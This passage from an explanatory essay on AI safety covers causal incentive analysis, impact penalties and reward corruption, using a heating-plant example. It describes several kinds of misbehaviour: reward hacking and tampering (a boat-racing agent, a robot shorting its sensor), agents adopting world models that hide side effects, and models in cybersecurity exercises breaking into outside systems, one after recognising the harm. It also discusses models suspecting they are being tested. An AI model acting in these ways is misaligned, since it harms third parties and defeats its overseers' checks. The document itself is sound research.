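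Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. No path then runs from the influenced opinions to the utility, so the instrumental control incentive disappears. The posts could still change the user's opinions, but only as a side effect.

### Identical data under every policy

Two influence diagrams can give the same joint distribution under every policy and still differ in their incentives. Everitt and colleagues demonstrate this with two pairs of diagrams in an appendix. In the first pair, the decision D affects both X and the utility U, and the diagrams differ only in whether an arrow also runs from X to U.

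Suppose an agent chooses D, which is either 0 or 1, and X copies D. In model A the utility U equals X, so the graph is D→X→U. In model B the utility equals D, so the graph is X←D→U. D, X and U are equal whatever the agent chooses, so no policy produces data that distinguish the models. Setting X directly does distinguish them, because if the agent chooses D=1 and somebody forces X to 0, the utility is 0 in model A and 1 in model B. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X in model A but not in model B.

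Value of control needs a slightly different example, because in model A choosing D=1 already gives X its best value, so control over X would gain the agent nothing. The original example has the same problem with the functions that Carey later printed for it in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024). X copies D, and the utility is X + D in one model and 2D in the other. In the first model, D=1 already yields a utility of 2, and setting X to 0 or 1 cannot improve on that. X therefore does not have positive value of control in that model, although Everitt and colleagues write that it does.

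Subtracting half a unit of utility when the agent chooses D=1 fixes this. The utility is then X − D/2 in model A and D/2 in model B. Both models still give 0.5 for D=1 and 0 for D=0. If the agent also controlled X, it could get 1 in model A by choosing D=0 and X=1, so the value of control is 0.5 in model A and zero in model B.

The two graphs in the first pair fit the same data only because of exact copying between D and X. If X matched D only 90% of the time, some records would have D=1 and X=0, and the utility in those records would show whether it follows X or D. The graphs are not Markov equivalent, since they join different pairs of variables, but exact copying creates independences that faithfulness would exclude. Needing exact copying limits the example, but not by much for software, where one variable often stores the value of another.

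The second pair of diagrams does not depend on exact copying. In the first diagram, Y influences X, the agent sees X before choosing D, and the utility U depends on X and D. The second diagram differs only in that X influences Y. Suppose X and Y are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, they agree 90% of the time, and the agent gets one unit of utility when D matches X. Every optimal policy sets D equal to X. Forcing Y to a different value therefore tends to change X and D in the first diagram, but changes neither in the second. So Y has a response incentive only in the first diagram, although the two are Markov equivalent and no record of Y, X, D and U could tell them apart.

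The same reversal can change value of control. Carey's functions for this pair make Y a fair coin flip, X a copy of Y, and the utility X + D. Controlling Y would raise the best expected utility from 1.5 to 2 in the first diagram but leave it at 1.5 in the second. With these functions, neither diagram has a response incentive, because D=1 is best whatever the agent sees.

### Why value of information is different

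Everitt and colleagues note that their results on value of information do not require a causal diagram. Calculating the value of observing X requires knowing how often each combination of X and the other observations occurs, and the expected utility of each decision given each combination. Both can be estimated from records, provided that the agent sometimes takes each possible decision in every situation. The calculation does not depend on what would happen if somebody changed X. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain that information can flow in both directions along an arrow, whereas influence flows only forward.

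The effects of the decision still matter, but an ordinary influence diagram already includes them because it gives a distribution for each policy. Such a diagram is also enough to find the minimal reduction, since the test for each information link uses only d-separation and the effects of the decision. The direction of the other arrows matters in the last step of the remaining three tests, which checks for a directed path from X or through X.

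Suppose an agent at the heating plant reads the number on the panel (G), reports whether the water pressure (W) is high, and gets one unit of utility for each correct report. The report has no other effects. The best policy is to repeat the number, which is right 90% of the time, whereas an agent that couldn't see the panel would be right half the time. Seeing the number therefore adds 0.4 to the agent's expected utility per report in all three graphs.

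The response incentives differ between the graphs. If a fault forces the pressure up, an agent that reads a gauge will report high pressure 90% of the time, but an agent that reads a set point will do so only 50% of the time, because forcing the pressure has no effect on the number. The pressure therefore has a response incentive in the two graphs where the number is a reading, but not in G→W→H. The flow to the neighbouring building (H) has a response incentive only in G←W←H. Before installation, both kinds of agent would have the same accuracy on records of past pressures and numbers, but only the agent that reads a gauge would be useful as an alarm for such faults.

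This example also illustrates that a diagram can show that an incentive is possible, but not that it exists. The flow passes the test for value of information in all three graphs because it is informative about the pressure even when the number is known. But with the plant's figures, seeing the flow as well would not improve the agent's reports. When the flow and the number agree, the agent would have reported that value anyway, and when they differ, high and low pressure are equally likely, so the reports would still be right 90% of the time.

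### A decision that sets the panel

Suppose the agent sets the number on the panel and gets one unit of utility whenever the pressure is high. Its decision replaces the number's usual causes. The table shows the agent's incentives. The value of control for each variable is how much the agent's expected utility would rise if it also controlled that variable.

| | G→W→H (set point) | G←W→H (reading) | G←W←H (reading, draw comes first) |
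|---|---|---|---|
| Best expected utility | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Instrumental control incentive | G and W | none | none |
| Value of controlling G | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of controlling W | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of controlling H | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The agent has no observations, so it has no response incentives. No variable has value of information either. If the number is a set point, every other variable is downstream of the decision. If it is a reading, the decision doesn't affect the utility, so no information could improve the decision.

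Trying the panel would show which instrumental control incentives exist, but it would not distinguish between the two graphs in which the number is a reading. Controlling the flow is worth 0.4 in the graph where the neighbour's draw drives the pressure, and zero in the other.

This disagreement has no consequences while the agent can reach only the panel. It would matter if somebody later gave the agent access to the neighbour's valves, because the agent would gain by forcing them open in one graph but not in the other.

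### A weaker meaning of "causal"

David Heckerman and Ross Shachter introduced the term "causal influence diagram" in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994), before the incentive criteria were developed. Their definition required less of a diagram than the criteria do. As Everitt and colleagues explain, both diagrams in each of the appendix's pairs count as causal under that definition, because every variable that responds to the decision is downstream of it. The other arrows need only represent the probabilities correctly.

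This weaker standard comes from a considered view of causation. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), Heckerman and Shachter object to treating "intervention" as a basic concept, because recognising an intervention requires causal knowledge. Suppose we test whether wealth makes people happy by giving somebody a large sum and telling them it is stolen. This is an intervention on wealth alone only if the person doesn't care where the money came from.

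One definition of cause starts from acts, consequences and states of the world, where an act and a state together determine every consequence. A variable is unresponsive to a decision if, in each possible state, it has the same value whichever act the agent chooses. A set of variables C causes Y, relative to some decisions, if Y stays the same whenever those decisions leave C unchanged, and no smaller set has this property. Causal claims therefore depend on which decisions are considered. For example, a person's sex might be a cause of breast cancer relative to an imagined change of chromosomes at conception, but not relative to surgery at birth.

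Their definition allows two variables to cause each other. In one of their examples, somebody bets on a coin toss and wins exactly when the bet matches the coin. Relative to the choice of bet, matching causes winning and winning causes matching. They point out that the symmetry would disappear if another decision controlled winning without affecting the match.

Models A and B have the same structure. Relative to D alone, X and U each cause the other in both models, so the question of which model is true arises only once there is a second decision that sets X. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram that is causal only in the weaker sense becomes fully causal if every variable has a decision that acts on it.

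The weaker notion is enough for an agent that only has to choose D. The best choice is D=1 in both model A and model B, and the agent gets the same utility in each. Heckerman and Shachter say that an ordinary influence diagram is adequate for making decisions, and they keep the stricter forms for counterfactual questions. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (1995) describes this as an advantage of their approach, since a decision may not require knowing whether a particular dependency is causal.

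The stronger notion, an instrumental control incentive, helps predict which redesigns of a system will change an agent's behaviour, even when its present behaviour is the same in models A and B. Suppose the designers disconnect X from D in both models and hold X at 0, while D=1 still reduces utility by half a unit. In model A, the utility becomes −D/2, so the agent switches to D=0. In model B, the utility remains D/2, so the agent keeps choosing D=1.

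### When designers know the arrows

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the causal relationships. They argue that this is less of a problem for incentive design than elsewhere, because many of the relationships follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. Carey repeats the point but adds that designers will sometimes know too little about the causal structure to apply the tests. Designers with abundant experimental data wouldn't need the tests, because they could measure properties such as fairness directly. The method is therefore most useful to someone who knows which variables affect which, but not the exact functions relating them.

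The reply works well for arrows that exist because of the training procedure. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a training method meant to stop agents from exploiting flaws in their reward over several steps. It trains each action only on the immediate reward and an approval score. Ordinary reinforcement learning also trains an action on later rewards, which gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA, the incentive covers only the state that the action immediately produces and the two rewards for that action. The designers know that later rewards are missing from the objective because they left them out. But they still need to know whether the people or programs that give approval take account of an action's later results, because that would restore a path through later states, whatever the designers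 intended.

Designers have much less reason to know the causal arrows in the agent's environment. The recommender's designers know what inputs it receives and how its clicks are counted, but they may not know whether posts change users' opinions or whether changed opinions lead to more clicks. The proposed redesign also depends on these facts about users. Everitt and colleagues warn that the click predictor must predict what the original user would click on. If its training data came from users whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, its predictions could include the effect the redesign was supposed to remove.

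Fairness cases have the same difficulty. The university built the grade predictor but not the school system. The response incentive on race depends on the arrow from race to high school. If some unmeasured feature of family background explained the whole association between race and high school, there would be no directed path from race to the predicted grade, and so no response incentive. Both accounts could fit the same records, and both would give the same best predictions.

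The designers of the plant's agent know that it sets the panel and that its utility depends on the pressure. They could ask whoever installed the panel whether it drives the pump, or a wiring diagram might show this. A design document would not show whether the neighbour's draw drives the pressure or responds to it unless the document also covered the neighbour's equipment.

Even complete knowledge of a system may not settle which diagram to draw, because the diagram also depends on what counts as the agent's objective. Carey gives the example of an agent that uses Q-learning, a method that estimates the expected reward from each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the utility in the diagram is the actual reward, the next state lies on a path from the action to the utility, and there is an instrumental control incentive on it. If the utility is the estimate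 itself, the path bypasses the next state, and any influence on that state is a side effect. The physical system is identical in both cases, and its influence on the next state could be just as harmful.

### Incentives when the graph is uncertain

Everitt, Fox and colleagues cite a result by Miller and colleagues that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model. They say it is still an open question which other incentives this applies to. An obvious next step would be to analyse incentives across all the diagrams that fit the evidence, but no work from 2025 or 2026 seems to do this.

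Some recent papers address parts of the problem. *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (2025) estimates causal effects when the existence or direction of some arrows is uncertain. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) introduces a "causal Bayesian game", in which the causal structure is uncertain. Causal influence diagrams are still in use, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises its problem with them.

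Such an analysis could begin by sorting causes into definite and possible ones. If the decision is a definite cause of X and X is a definite cause of the utility, every graph in the class admits an instrumental control incentive on X. If either relation holds in no graph, no graph admits the incentive. In the remaining cases, one must check whether both relations hold in the same graph, as the incentive requires.

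Suppose an agent at the plant sets the pressure and gets its utility from the flow. No graph in the class contains the path W→G→H, so checking the three graphs one at a time rules out an incentive to control the flow by way of the panel, even though the records don't determine the direction of any arrow. Checking the two relations separately would suggest that the agent might have this incentive, because the pressure is a possible cause of the number on the panel and that number is a possible cause of the flow.

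## Side effects predicted by rival models

An agent can change a variable without having an incentive to. Suppose an agent at the heating plant sets the water pressure (W) and gets one unit of utility whenever the pressure is low, because low pressure saves fuel. The flow to the neighbouring building (H) doesn't affect this utility in any of the three graphs, so none of them admits an instrumental control incentive on the flow. But in the two graphs where the pressure affects the flow, setting the pressure to low cuts the chance of high flow from 50% to 10%.

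The lost flow is a side effect, a change the agent causes in something outside its task. The changed variable need not affect the agent's utility, as it must for an instrumental control incentive. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent that has to get somewhere quickly and breaks a vase on the shortest route. The agent gets nothing from breaking the vase, so an analysis of its incentives would overlook the vase.

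### How an impact penalty works

Designers could forbid each unwanted change separately, but they would have to think of every one in advance. An impact penalty instead makes the agent pay for changing the world in general. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a baseline, which is the state of the world to compare against. It is usually one in which the agent does nothing.
2. Predict the state that follows the action, and predict the baseline state.
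3. Measure the deviation between the two.
4. Subtract a multiple of the deviation from the task reward.

The agent then maximises r − β × d(s; b), where r is the task reward, s is the state after the action, b is the baseline state, d is the deviation of s from b, and β is a weight. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase because the shortcut adds little reward, but it still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

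The choice of baseline affects how the agent behaves. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would irreversibly change the starting state, so agents that used the starting state as their baseline took the dish off the belt, although they could have reached their goal just as quickly without touching it. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this problem but causes another. An agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline world. In both cases the penalty creates an instrumental control incentive, since without it the fate of the sushi or the vase would not affect the agent's total reward.

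The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state that would result if the agent did nothing at just the current step. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, so it gains nothing by undoing the change later. To catch delayed effects, the agent predicts what would follow from both the actual state and the baseline state if it took no further action. This baseline avoided both kinds of bad behaviour in small grid worlds. It works poorly when doing nothing is itself disastrous. If a self-driving car would crash whenever the agent did nothing, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

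#### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Early work on the deviation measure produced two formulas that later methods still build on. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states and the sum covers every state x. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already in x and 0 if it can never get there. In the discounted version, R(s; x) falls as the number of steps needed to reach x rises. A simpler measure, based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so it penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred.

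Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward of type i that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then acted optimally for that reward, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. AUP divides the penalty by Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies the result by a weight λ, and subtracts it from the task reward. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The scaled penalty was then 1 and the net reward was 1 − λ, so agents with λ above 1 never finished the task this way.

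The auxiliary rewards do not need to describe what people care about. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and as few as five were enough to avoid side effects in their tests. AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. A version that learned by trial and error still disabled the switch, because comparing the action with a single step of inaction misses most of any delayed effect.

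Later work changes parts of this design. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only changes for the worse, so it loses the benefit AUP sought by counting gains. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function in place of the Q-values and adjusts λ while the agent operates, with guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This removes much of the guesswork about λ, but somebody has to notice the undesirable outcomes for the adjustment to work.

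### Both predictions depend on the causal model

The early experiments did not require a choice between causal models. Krakovna and colleagues computed their baselines with a perfect model of the environment, and Turner and colleagues' planning agents also had perfect models. The agents that learned AUP by trial and error did not need a model, but they tried random actions over thousands of episodes. An agent at the plant could learn the same way only by repeatedly changing the neighbour's flow.

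*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this research, lists the world model as a third part of the problem, alongside the baseline and the measure of impact. Naiff and Goel argue that a penalty should count only effects the agent can predict, because even lifting a finger eventually changes the weather. The penalty therefore has to be calculated using the agent's own model. They also describe a measure by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein that compares billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, with and without the agent.

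A version with one feature is enough for the plant. Its penalty is the size of the change in the probability that the flow is high. If the agent does nothing, this probability stays at 0.5. Forcing the pressure high or low changes it by 0.4 in G→W→H and G←W→H, so the penalty in those models is 0.4. In G←W←H the probability does not change, so the penalty is zero.

A designer might try to avoid choosing a graph by training a program on the records to predict the flow from the pressure. Since P(H=1 | W=1) is 0.9, this program would give a penalty of 0.4 whichever graph is true. If the neighbour's draw drives the pressure, the penalty is unwarranted, and the agent may give up a useful action unnecessarily. The opposite error is worse for the neighbour. An agent that is sure of G←W←H expects no penalty for lowering the pressure, and if that graph is wrong, the agent may cut off the neighbour's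 heating to save a little fuel.

The table compares these penalties with some that also count changes in the number on the panel (G) and some that count only those changes. The average gives each graph a probability of one third.

| Penalised variables | G→W→H | G←W→H | G←W←H | Average | From correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.4 |
| G | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.4 |
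| G and H | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.8 |

The last row is never zero, because acting on the pressure changes the number or the flow in every graph. An agent penalized for changing either one cannot avoid the penalty by choosing a convenient graph. But the number on a panel may not matter to anybody, in which case the penalty would discourage a harmless action in the third graph.

#### Averaging over the models

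With equal probabilities and β = 1, the agent's expected penalty for changing the flow is 0.27. If lowering the pressure is worth 0.3, the agent lowers it, even though the penalty would exceed the benefit in two of the three graphs. This is reasonable if the penalty measures the harm accurately and a small chance of a large harm is as acceptable as a small harm that is certain. An agent that used the largest penalty from any of the models, 0.4, would leave the pressure alone, though such worst-case rules have their own drawbacks.

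The size of the penalty can depend on whether the agent averages across models before or after computing it. In the two models from the earlier discussion of bounds, forcing the number to 1 changes the probability of high pressure from 0.5 to 0.45 in one model and to 0.95 in the other. The penalties on the pressure are 0.05 and 0.45, which average 0.25. If the agent averages the predictions first, it gets a probability of 0.7 and a penalty of only 0.2, because the fall in one model partly cancels the rise in the other. Opposite effects of equal size would cancel completely, and the agent would receive no penalty for an action that changes the pressure in both models. Computing the penalty within each model and then averaging is therefore safer.

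The averaged penalty also depends heavily on the agent's prior probabilities for the graphs. If the agent gives G←W←H a prior probability of 98%, its penalty for changing the flow is 0.008. Passive observation won't change that figure, because all three graphs predict the same records.

#### When the models disagree about the baseline

So far, the models' predictions have been the same for what happens if the agent does nothing, but they can differ if the baseline is a world in which it never acted. Suppose the agent has forced the pressure high, sees that the flow is high, and has no other information. If the draw drives the pressure, the flow would have been high anyway. In the other two graphs, with the disturbances described earlier, a high flow means that no disturbance flipped it. Without the agent's action, the flow would therefore still have matched the pressure, which would have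 been high with probability 0.5. The deviation from the baseline is therefore zero in the first model and 0.5 in the other two.

The agent cannot rerun the past to check this, and the same problem affects definitions of harm that compare events with what would otherwise have happened. Naiff and Goel point out that a baseline of future inaction needs only causal predictions, not counterfactuals. This is another advantage of the stepwise baseline, which starts from the agent's actual situation.

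### Whether experience corrects the penalty

A mistaken agent that acted on the pressure would eventually correct its mistake if it saw the flow, but it might not see the flow. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) studies agents that are unsure which causal model is true and observe only some of the effects of their actions. It defines a steady state as one in which the agent takes the action that is best given its beliefs, and the resulting feedback is consistent with those beliefs.

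The plant has such a steady state. Suppose the pressure drives both the number and the flow (G←W→H), but the agent is sure that the flow drives the pressure, which drives the number (G←W←H), and it can see only the panel. It lowers the pressure, expecting the number to be low 90% of the time, and that is what it sees. The agent could deprive the neighbour of heat for years while everything it observed confirmed its model.

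In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents ask one another for favours, some of which can harm an absent team. Without any safeguard, agents granted 77.5% of requests, and 43.9% of the risky favours did harm. A side-effect penalty reduced that share to 24.1%, partly because agents granted fewer requests (70.5%). Feedback that identified which piece of code had broken the absent team's tests reduced it to 20.7%, while agents granted 87% of requests. Showing agents the errors from the previous round was almost as effective as the penalty, at 25.5%, and they still granted 82.5%. The differences in harm among these remedies are modest, but the experiment suggests that feedback has a clearer benefit in helping agents find a safe way to grant a favour instead of refusing it.

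Another approach is to build causal structure into the model an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) found clear benefits for predictions over several steps and for actions on two variables at once. For actions on one variable, in one environment, the difference from the best alternative was within the noise. The tests used small artificial systems in which the agent knew which variables its actions targeted. Planning with any of the learned models fell far short of planning with perfect knowledge.

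### Penalties that change with the model

When an agent learns more about the world, its penalties can change even if the effects of its actions do not. Naiff and Goel warn that its measure of impact may then stop matching what people mean by impact. Suppose an action permanently prevents high flow, and the neighbour loses the same heating however the agent models the flow. If the model has two states, low flow and high flow, the action makes one of the two unreachable, and the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is 1/2. If a more detailed model divides high flow into three grades, three of four states become unreachable and the penalty is 3/4. If it divides low flow into three grades instead, only one of four becomes unreachable and the penalty is 1/4.

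Naiff and Goel also argue that an agent has an incentive to adopt a model that predicts low impact. They compare this with reward tampering, in which an agent changes its reward signal instead of doing its task, but they think the incentive to tamper with a world model is even stronger. Reward tampering gets the agent only a false signal, whereas a model that predicts low impact lets it pursue its goals in the real world. At the time, they found little research on either this problem or the effect of learning more.

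An agent at the plant could bring its penalty on the flow to zero by switching to G←W←H. An audit of the model's accuracy would not reveal the switch, because the two models are observationally equivalent and predict the records equally well. But the agent's incentive to switch depends on how it evaluates the change. If it used its present model to evaluate what it would do after switching, it would still count the neighbour's lost flow against the switch. Training could also produce the same bias without any plan by the agent. If the penalty comes from a model that the agent learns, and training favours whatever earns the most reward after the penalty is subtracted, it will tend to favour models in which high-reward actions have no side effects.

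Increasing the weight on the penalty does not help if the agent is sure of the wrong graph and so calculates a penalty of zero. Naiff and Goel describe a natural way of choosing the weight, which is to start so high that the agent does nothing and then reduce the weight until it completes its task. This method can fail here, because an agent that was sure of G←W←H would lower the pressure even at the highest weight. Its designers might take this as evidence that the action was harmless.

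### Test environments and the real world

The same problem arises when an AI system can't tell whether it is in a test. Its commands reach only a simulated network in one causal model, but somebody else's computers in the other. If the system would see the same things in both, it can't tell from its observations which model is correct, even though its actions have outside consequences in only one.

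Suppose an agent's action would cause no outside harm in a simulation, but in the real world would incur a penalty ten times the value of completing the task. An agent that averages over the two models should refrain if it thinks the environment has more than a 10% chance of being real. If its instructions say that it is in a simulation and it believes them, the expected penalty falls almost to zero.

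Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases of this kind. Anthropic was testing its Claude models on cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

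A mistaken belief about the environment is only part of the explanation. Anthropic also altered one transcript to include stronger signs that the environment was real. Claude Mythos 5 then recognised that its actions were more likely to harm somebody outside the exercise, but it attacked anyway. Better information did not prevent the attack because the model's choice also depended on how much weight it gave to the harm it foresaw. In some of the original incidents, however, the models tried to stop the task.

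Models also consider, unprompted, that they might be in a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts. An impact penalty would need the probability the model assigned to being in a test, which this figure doesn't measure.

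It is also unclear how much predicted consequences influence what these models do. *Propensity Inference* (2026) varied how effective an unsanctioned action would be and found only small effects on whether models took it. This is some evidence that they respond less to consequences than to whatever stands out in the situation described to them. But the experiment did not establish whether the models believed what they were told about effectiveness, so they may have responded to consequences that they predicted using a different causal model from the one the researchers intended.

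## Reward tampering and models that reward data cannot separate

Suppose the designers of the heating plant's agent want high water pressure (W), and they give it one unit of reward for every hour in which the number on the panel (G) is 1. The agent writes a 1 on the panel and leaves it there. If the number is a set point, this is ordinary control, because the pump follows the panel and the pressure is high 90% of the time. If the number is a reading, the agent is tampering with a measurement, and the pressure is high only half the time.

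The agent gets the full reward in both cases, so if it sees only its actions and rewards, it cannot learn which graph is true, even by intervening on the panel. With a pressure gauge, it could learn what the panel does, but not whether the designers wanted high pressure or a high number.

### Rewards that may be false

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents whose rewards may be wrong. Their model, a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*, has three parts:

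- a finite set of states and a set of actions, with fixed probabilities for the next state given the current state and action
- a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1 for each state s
- a corruption function Cₛ for each state, which turns the true reward into the observed reward, Cₛ(R(s))

The agent sees the states and the observed rewards, but never the true rewards. In one real case, a boat-racing agent scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race. In a hypothetical case, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

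A policy's *regret* in an environment is how much less true reward it is expected to get over t steps than the best policy for that environment. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across the environments it might face. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which says that if the true rewards and the corruption could be anything, every policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each environment with another in which high and low true rewards are swapped.

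1. Take any environment with true reward R and corruption C. Its twin has the same transitions, the true reward 1 − R(s), and the corruption C′ₛ(r) = Cₛ(1 − r), which undoes the reversal.
2. The observed reward in the twin is C′ₛ(1 − R(s)) = Cₛ(R(s)), the same as in the original. Every history therefore has the same probability in both environments, and a policy behaves identically in them.
3. At every step, the true rewards in the two environments add up to 1. If a policy expects a true return of V over t steps in the original, it expects t − V in the twin.
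4. Let M and m be the highest and lowest expected returns that any policy can get in the original. The highest in the twin is t − m. The policy's regret is therefore M − V in the original and (t − m) − (t − V) = V − m in the twin.
5. These two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original. Starting from the environment where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

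In the house robot example, the robot either stands in the shower or bakes cakes at each of t steps, and its sensor shows 1 in both places. In one environment, showering is worth 0 and baking is worth 1. In the twin, these values are reversed. If the robot expects to spend n steps in the shower, its regret is n in the first environment and t − n in the twin, so the larger of the two is at least t/2. A robot that divides its time evenly has regret t/2 in both environments, while one that always bakes has regret 0 in the first and t in the twin.

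The two environments are observationally equivalent relative to the agent's entire history, whatever the agent does. This is worse than at the plant, where an experiment with a pressure gauge tells the graphs apart. The robot can't run such an experiment, because the true reward affects nothing it can see except the corrupted signal.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true rewards. They use it to show that an agent needs some assumption about corruption. But they go too far in concluding that no agent can outperform a random agent without such an assumption. If nine of the robot's ten actions lead to the shower, a robot that picks actions at random has a worst-case regret of 0.9t, compared with 0.5t for one that splits its time evenly between the shower and elsewhere.

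### Treating the reward as evidence

An agent might avoid the problem by using the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues compare two Bayesian agents, which start with prior probabilities for the possible environments and update them. One maximises expected observed reward, the other expected true reward.

They also make the problem easier by assuming that the agents can reach any state and stay there, that at most q states are corrupt, and that high true rewards are common. Even so, when q is at least 2, some sets of environments give both agents a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/N per step in the long run, where N is the number of states that might be corrupt.

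Suppose there are ten such states, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After exploring them all, the second agent settles in the state that shows 1, because under its prior high observed rewards are evidence of high true rewards. But in one possible environment, two states are corrupt. The state that shows 1 has a true reward of 0.1, and the state that shows 0.1 has a true reward of 1. The agent then gets 0.9 less at every step than it would in the best state, and never detects the loss.

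This is a worst case, and an agent with an accurate prior does as well as possible on average. But if its prior about which states are corrupt is inaccurate, the agent cannot use the rewards to correct it.

### Learning about one state while in another

The robot can observe the reward for showering only in the shower, which is where its sensor fails. *Decoupled feedback* lets an agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask somebody how good it is to stand in the shower. In the formal version, an agent in state s receives a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state, and any corruption depends on s, not on the state the report describes.

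If at most q states corrupt the reports, the agent can learn a state's true reward either from a report received in a state it knows to be safe or by majority vote among reports received in more than 2q states. The vote works because at most q of the reports are wrong, which leaves at least q + 1 that are correct and agree. With q = 1, the robot might hear that showering is worth 1 when it is in the shower, but 0 when it is in the kitchen and in the hall. It can conclude that showering is worth 0. Sometimes fewer reports are enough. When q = 1, two matching reports from different states must be true, because at most one of them could be wrong.

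When every state meets one of these conditions, the average regret of the Bayesian agent that aims at true reward falls to zero in the long run. But the agent can't learn q from the reports, because without a limit on corruption it can't tell a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in the same way. The method also assumes that the errors come from the agent's surroundings. If the person in the kitchen wrongly believes that showering is valuable and repeats this in every room, all the votes will agree on the wrong value.

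Learning from people's behaviour can run into the same ambiguity. In another example from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, an agent infers what a person wants from that person's actions. Whenever the person is in one of two states, the agent sees them apparently trying to stay, but half the time they end up in the other state. The person may want to stay and fail half the time, or they may want to leave and succeed half the time, with the agent misperceiving what they are trying to do. Both explanations predict the same observations. An agent that considers misperception less likely will choose to remain in the first state, even if the person wants to leave it.

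#### Choosing at random among high rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues ran experiments on *quantilisation*, which is meant for agents that lack the cross-checks decoupled feedback provides. They did not test decoupled feedback itself. A quantilising agent explores every state and then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. Under the easy conditions above, with 0.1% of states corrupt and the best threshold, its regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

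The test environment was a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. There were one, two or four goal squares worth 0.9 each, and the remaining squares were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, averaged over 100 runs. The softmax version of Q-learning chooses actions more randomly than the ordinary version but still favours those with high estimated rewards.

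| Agent | 1 goal square | 2 goal squares | 4 goal squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning's observed reward was about 0.92 in all three cases, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square. An agent that picked evenly among the corrupt and goal squares would average a true reward of 0.45 with one goal square, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The quantilising agents came fairly close to these averages with two or four goal squares, but with one, the agents with the two higher thresholds did far worse. Results also varied widely between runs, since an agent that picks the corrupt square stays there.

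### The box and the camera

Corrupt reward processes limit what an agent can learn. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider what a very capable agent would conclude about its rewards and predict that it would tamper with them. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

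In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Two models fit everything the agent has seen. In the *distal* model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the *proximal* model, it equals the number in the camera's image.

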